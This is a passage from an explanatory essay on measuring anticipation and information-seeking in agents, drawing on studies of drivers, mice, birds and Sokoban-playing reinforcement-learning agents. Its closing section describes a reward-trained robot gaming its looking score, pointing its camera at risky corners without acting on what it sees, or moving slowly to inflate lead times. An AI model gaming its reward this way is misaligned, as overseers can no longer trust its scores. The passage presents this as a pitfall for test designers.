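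Both groups looked significantly more often where a danger could be hidden, so neither was glancing about at random. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that training taught drivers when to look, not just to look more. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The gap between the two differences is 13.8 points, and with so few drivers, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

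The measure rises with driving experience. In an earlier simulator study that the paper summarises, learners responded to possible hidden dangers 35.1% of the time, drivers aged 18 to 26 did so 50.3% of the time, and drivers aged 60 to 75 did so 66.2% of the time. He and Donmez (2020) also found that experienced drivers looked more at clues to what was about to happen and more often acted on them in advance.

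The ordinary stretches of road differed from the risky scenes in many ways besides the hidden danger. A simulator allows closer matching. The delivery robot can approach the same corner twice, once with the side street behind the wall open and once with a locked gate across the street. The gate must be visible from a distance so the robot can tell that no cyclist can come out. AgentAbstain does much the same for language-model agents, using paired tasks that differ in one detail.

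The tester can also let a cyclist appear in some of the open streets, which Pradhan and colleagues avoided doing. A person who remembers the cyclist may be more watchful in later scenes, but a robot that has stopped learning will not be, provided that the tester clears its memory between trials.

A finer test varies how much is hidden. *Visual uncertainty and task demands shape active sensing strategies in mice* (Benquet, Sainsbury and colleagues, July 2026) describes such a test with mice that moved freely in front of a screen. The screen showed a 3D scene from the mouse's viewpoint and changed as the mouse moved. The mice had learned to choose a white teardrop over a black one by walking to the white one's side of the arena.

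The researchers then put virtual walls in front of both shapes, with a narrow gap in the middle. In EPFL's *Mice actively seek better views to make visual decisions* (2026), the hardest version in the first experiment left only 10% of each shape visible from the starting area, but a mouse could see more by walking closer. Across five levels of difficulty, the less the mice could see, the closer they went before choosing. When most of the shape was hidden, they also slowed down, took more winding paths and sometimes turned back as new evidence came into view.

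The mice's response grew step by step with the amount hidden, which general timidity can't easily explain. Walking closer improved their view, and the mice that went closer tended to choose correctly more often in the hardest trials, though slowing and winding might only be signs of hesitation. The study is evidence that mice look when information is missing, but not that they look early enough to avoid harm, because they faced no danger and, as far as the published summaries show, no deadline.

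### Lead time

A look at the right corner is useless if it comes too late. Lead time is

time of the point of no return − time when the agent resolved the uncertainty

Suppose the delivery robot travels at 4 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and has a latency of 0.1 seconds. It needs 2 m to stop, so its point of no return is 2 m before the place where it would meet a cyclist. If it swings wide and sees the whole side street from 6 m away, its lead time is 4 m ÷ 4 m/s, or 1 second. If it keeps close to the wall and sees the street only from 2.2 m away, its lead time is 0.05 seconds.

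The tester has to decide when the uncertainty counts as resolved. If the robot reports a probability, this could be when it reaches 95% either way. Otherwise, the tester can use the moment when the decisive part of the street comes into view. That gives the longest lead time the robot could have had, since it may not have noticed what it saw.

Biologists have long used a similar measure, the distance at which an animal flees. *Birds Flush Early and Avoid the Rush* (Samia and Blumstein, 2015) describes the method. An observer walks straight towards a relaxed bird at 0.5 m/s, dropping one marker at the start, another when the bird turns to watch and a third when it flees. If the bird notices the observer at 40 m and flees at 30 m, it has watched for 20 seconds.

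Of 178 bird species in the United States and Australia, 140 fled significantly sooner after noticing danger than chance would predict, and only four fled later. One explanation is that watching a predator takes attention away from feeding, so birds may flee early to stop having to watch, not necessarily to gather information. Because the bird has already detected the danger when it flees, early flight is a better measure of its safety margin than of its foresight.

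A bird can't flee from something it hasn't noticed, so its flight distance can't exceed the distance at which it became alert. The two distances therefore tend to rise together even if birds flee at random points. To account for this, Samia and Blumstein compare the birds with a random model that has the same limit, an approach that *Phi Index* introduced. Similarly, an agent that starts farther from a corner has more room for a long lead time, so a tester should use the same starting distances for every agent.

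Averages can also mislead. Husby (2025), in *Recommendations on How to Use Flight Initiation Distance Data in Birds*, measured the flight distances of 1,075 flocks of waterbirds in Norway. Wading birds fled at about 50 m on average, but a path 50 m away would still scare off nearly 40% of them. Husby therefore recommends plotting the proportion of birds that flee at each distance. For a robot, the proportion of lead times below zero matters more than the average lead time, because a negative lead time at a corner means the robot found out too late.

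### Adding a delay

Delaying the robot's response tests whether its success depends on lead time. A 200-millisecond delay cuts the lead time by the same amount. The robot that swung wide still has 0.8 seconds to spare, while the one that kept close to the wall now responds 0.15 seconds too late. If the success rate drops sharply after a small delay, the agent was relying on its reflexes.

It is better to hide only the cyclist from the robot's sensors for the first 200 milliseconds than to delay every command, which can make a robot wobble or oversteer even on an empty road. The tester should also add this detection delay in scenes where the cyclist is clearly visible from far away. If the robot fails there too, something other than a lack of foresight is causing the failure.

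Neuroscience News' *Anxious people quicker to flee danger* describes a related experiment on people that varied the speed of the threat instead. Volunteers earned more money the longer they waited before fleeing a virtual predator, but received an electric shock if it caught them. Anxious volunteers fled earlier than others when the predator attacked slowly, but at about the same time when it attacked fast. A test with only fast attacks would have missed this difference.

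The anxious volunteers escaped more often but earned less. Whether they were too cautious depends on how much money avoiding a shock is worth, so timing alone can't show that an agent has the right amount of caution.

### Three agents compared

The following figures are invented. Three delivery robots each pass 100 corners where a cyclist could come out and 100 matching corners where a locked gate prevents this. The anticipator looks mainly where danger is possible, the timid robot looks almost everywhere and drives slowly, and the reactor drives fast and brakes well. Lead times and success rates come from further trials in which a cyclist comes out at the open corners.

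| Measure | Anticipator | Timid robot | Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks where a danger is possible | 60% | 60% | 2% |
| Looks where it is impossible | 15% | 55% | 2% |
| Difference | 45 points | 5 points | 0 points |
| Median lead time | 1.2 s | 1.3 s | 0.1 s |
| Avoids the cyclist, normal latency | 97% | 98% | 96% |
| Avoids the cyclist, 200 ms delay | 94% | 97% | 35% |

The success rates at normal latency are nearly equal, so they barely distinguish the robots. How often each robot looks at dangerous corners identifies the reactor, but the timid robot and the anticipator score the same on this measure. Lead time and the delay have the same weakness, because a slow robot also has plenty of time to stop.

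With 100 corners of each kind, the tester can use the difference between the two kinds to identify the anticipator, but not to distinguish the timid robot from the reactor. The timid robot's 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. The tester would need roughly 800 corners of each kind to distinguish the timid robot from the reactor.

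The three robots differ in how often they look at gated corners, but this figure is hard to interpret by itself because a reactor that glanced aside at random 15% of the time would match the anticipator on this measure. Telling all three robots apart takes at least two measures. The anticipator shows a large difference and withstands the delay, the timid robot shows little difference but withstands the delay, and the reactor neither shows a large difference nor withstands the delay.

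Even this pair of measures would misjudge some robots. A fourth robot might turn its camera towards the right corners, with the same 60% and 15%, but ignore the images. If it also drove slowly, it would withstand the delay and appear to be anticipating.

### Taking the information out of a look

To identify the fourth robot, the tester can let it look but replace what it sees with a real view from another episode. When the robot looks into a street with a cyclist, the simulator shows it the same street empty, and vice versa. A real view is better than a blank image, because the robot may never have seen a blank image and could behave strangely for that reason alone. After the swap, a robot that uses what it sees will slow down for empty streets and speed past occupied ones, while one that ignores what it sees will behave as before.

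In the Tiger problem, the tester could replace each sound with a coin toss. After five listens, an agent that follows the majority would then choose the right door 50% of the time instead of 97.3%. An agent that listens five times and then opens a door at random would score 50% either way.

This step matters because looking often accompanies success but may not cause it. In *Mice wiggle a wheel to boost the salience of low visual contrast*, mice with their heads held still turned a wheel that moved a picture on a screen. When the picture was faint, they sometimes wiggled the wheel, and their accuracy was 6.0% higher when they did. Wiggling may have made the picture easier to see, but mice may also wiggle more when they are paying attention. Disconnecting the wheel from the picture in some trials would help separate these explanations.

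If changing the view has no effect, the tester still has to score each stage separately, as ActiveArena and ATRBench do, to find out where the process failed.

### Changing the price and the stakes

An agent that weighs the benefit of each observation against its penalty should make fewer observations when the penalty rises. The Tiger problem with a deadline provides an exact standard for this behavior, assuming that the agent has time for as many listens as it wants and fixes the number in advance.

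| Penalty for each listen | Best number of listens |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 40 | 0 |

An agent that listens five times whatever the penalty for listening has learned a habit that happens to be right when the penalty is 1. But the test is fair only if the agent can tell that the penalty has changed, so the designer should include the penalty in what the agent observes and vary it during training. Otherwise, the agent has no reason to listen more or less often.

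For the delivery robot, the tester can vary the chance that a look averts a crash, the loss from that crash and the penalty for looking. The tester can then check whether the robot starts to look when the chance multiplied by the loss exceeds the penalty. On a busy street, nobody can compute the best policy exactly, but the robot should still look more often when crashes are worse or cyclists are more common, and less often when looking takes longer.

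Changing the stakes also helps show why an agent seeks information. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (2025) simulated one agent that sought reward and another that sought information. Each chose repeatedly between two options, and the better option sometimes switched. The two agents behaved broadly alike as the uncertainty changed, so varying only the uncertainty may not distinguish them. Making the hidden fact irrelevant to reward should distinguish them better, because an agent that seeks reward will stop giving up reward to learn it.

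Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer (2019), in *Anticipatory Thinking*, combine benefits and costs in a single score, which doesn't depend on whether the danger actually occurs:

(dangers prepared for ÷ dangers identified) × (1 − cost of preparing ÷ total impact of those dangers)

In their example, the wind could blow a simulated traveller into a sandpit at any of four points on its route. Getting out takes three actions without a grappling hook, or one with it. Getting the hook ready takes two actions. If the impact of each gust is the two actions that the hook saves, the score is (4 ÷ 4) × (1 − 2 ÷ 8), or 0.75.

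It is sensible to judge preparation separately from luck, since an agent that looks carefully into side streets will find nothing most of the time. But the score counts only dangers the agent identified, so a traveller that thought of one gust and prepared for it would get full marks on the first part of the formula. In a test, the tester should supply the list of dangers.

### Unfamiliar settings

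An agent that has memorised its training streets can score well on all of these measures. The tester should repeat them with new walls, hedges and parked vans, and with dangers other than cyclists, such as a child on a scooter. The mice in the teardrop experiment passed a test of this kind. They had learned to tell the shapes apart in full view, and they moved closer for a better look the first time they met the walls.

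Each new setting still needs a matched safe version, since an agent may slow down only because everything looks strange. If it slows just as much when the gate is locked, it is responding to novelty rather than to what the wall might hide.

### Evidence from inside the agent

Testers can also examine an agent's internal state for signs that it expects danger before it acts. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested how much such evidence helps predict behaviour. They trained four kinds of agent to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, then trained a separate network to predict each agent's next five moves. A prediction counted as correct only if all five moves were right.

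MuZero is an agent that searches through possible futures before each move. The predictor was right 40% of the time when it saw only the board and MuZero's current move, and 87% of the time when it also saw the sequence of moves MuZero had explored most. Two of the agents had no explicit plan, so the predictor received their internal activity instead, which improved its predictions only moderately.

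The researchers also painted a random empty square blue and predicted whether the agent would stand on it within five moves. The internal activity of the two agents without explicit plans did not improve these predictions. Chung and colleagues think the agents could ignore the blue square because it had no effect on reward. The same could happen with a danger to other people. If hitting a cyclist carries no penalty, the robot may have no internal signal about cyclists for a tester to find.

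Applied to the delivery robot, the test would have four steps:

1. Record the robot's internal activity as it approaches open and gated streets.
2. Train a simple classifier on some of these recordings to predict whether a cyclist could come out, and test it on new streets.
3. Find the earliest moment when it does better than a similar classifier that sees only the robot's sensor readings.
4. Compare that moment with the moment when the robot's speed or path first changes.

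The comparison with sensor readings is essential because a powerful classifier could infer that a wall hides a street even if the robot never had. If the classifier can also tell whether a cyclist is actually there before any evidence reaches the robot, the simulator is probably leaking that information.

Even a clear early signal doesn't prove that the robot uses it. Chung and colleagues point out that an agent's internal activity may help a predictor either because it contains a plan or because it describes the present situation in a form that is easier to learn from. A robot could represent "blind corner" to stay on the pavement but never use that representation to choose its speed.

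To find out whether the signal the classifier found affects the robot's decision, the tester has to change that signal. Weakening it at an open street should make the robot drive faster, and strengthening it at a gated street should make the robot slow down. Random changes of the same size provide a control, as in Bush, Chung and colleagues' experiment with a Sokoban network. If the robot's behaviour stays the same, the signal probably plays little part in the decision.

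Another way to predict what an agent will do is to run a copy of it in a learned model of its world. With an accurate model, this simulation predicted the two agents without explicit plans very well. When the researchers made the models less accurate, its predictions of moves generally worsened more than those based on explicit plans. This makes simulation less dependable on a busy street, where accurate models are hard to build.

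### When looking becomes the goal

People can get better at spotting hazards on a test without becoming safer. Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016) tested an updated version of a driving course on 5,251 newly licensed Californians aged 16 to 18 in *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training*. Those who took the course found an average of 1.98 of nine pictured hazards before it and 6.77 after. Both tests used the same nine scenes, and the comparison group didn't take the test a second time, so part of the gain may have come from practice.

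Over the next year, the course had no significant effect on crashes overall. Men who had taken it had 23.7% fewer crashes than men who hadn't. Women who had taken it had 10.7% more than women who hadn't, but that difference could be due to chance. Hazard scores from before and after the course were both unrelated to crashes, possibly because clicking on a picture is too different from driving.

In its review of driver training, NHTSA cites a study in which new drivers who failed a hazard-perception test were more likely to crash in the following year. It also describes a review of 19 training studies, which all found that hazard-perception skills improved but did not examine crashes. A designer should check whether robots that score better on looking for hazards also crash less.

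The risk is greater for an agent trained by reward, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, even if it doesn't reflect the skill. Suppose the robot earns 0.5 for each look, minus a penalty of 0.2. It gains 0.3 from every look, so it will look into both open and gated streets. Comparing matched scenes would expose this. But if the designer rewards looks only at open streets, the robot can learn to turn its camera towards each one without slowing down. Its looks will then seem as well chosen as the anticipator's, even though it doesn't act on what it sees.

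Other measures can also be gamed, since a robot rewarded for long lead times or for withstanding delays can learn to move slowly. The designer can avoid these incentives by rewarding safe and prompt deliveries, keeping the looking scores out of training, and testing on corners the robot has never seen. If the designer uses the scores to guide repeated retraining, each round will need new corners, because choosing the version that scores best also fits the robot to the corners in the test.
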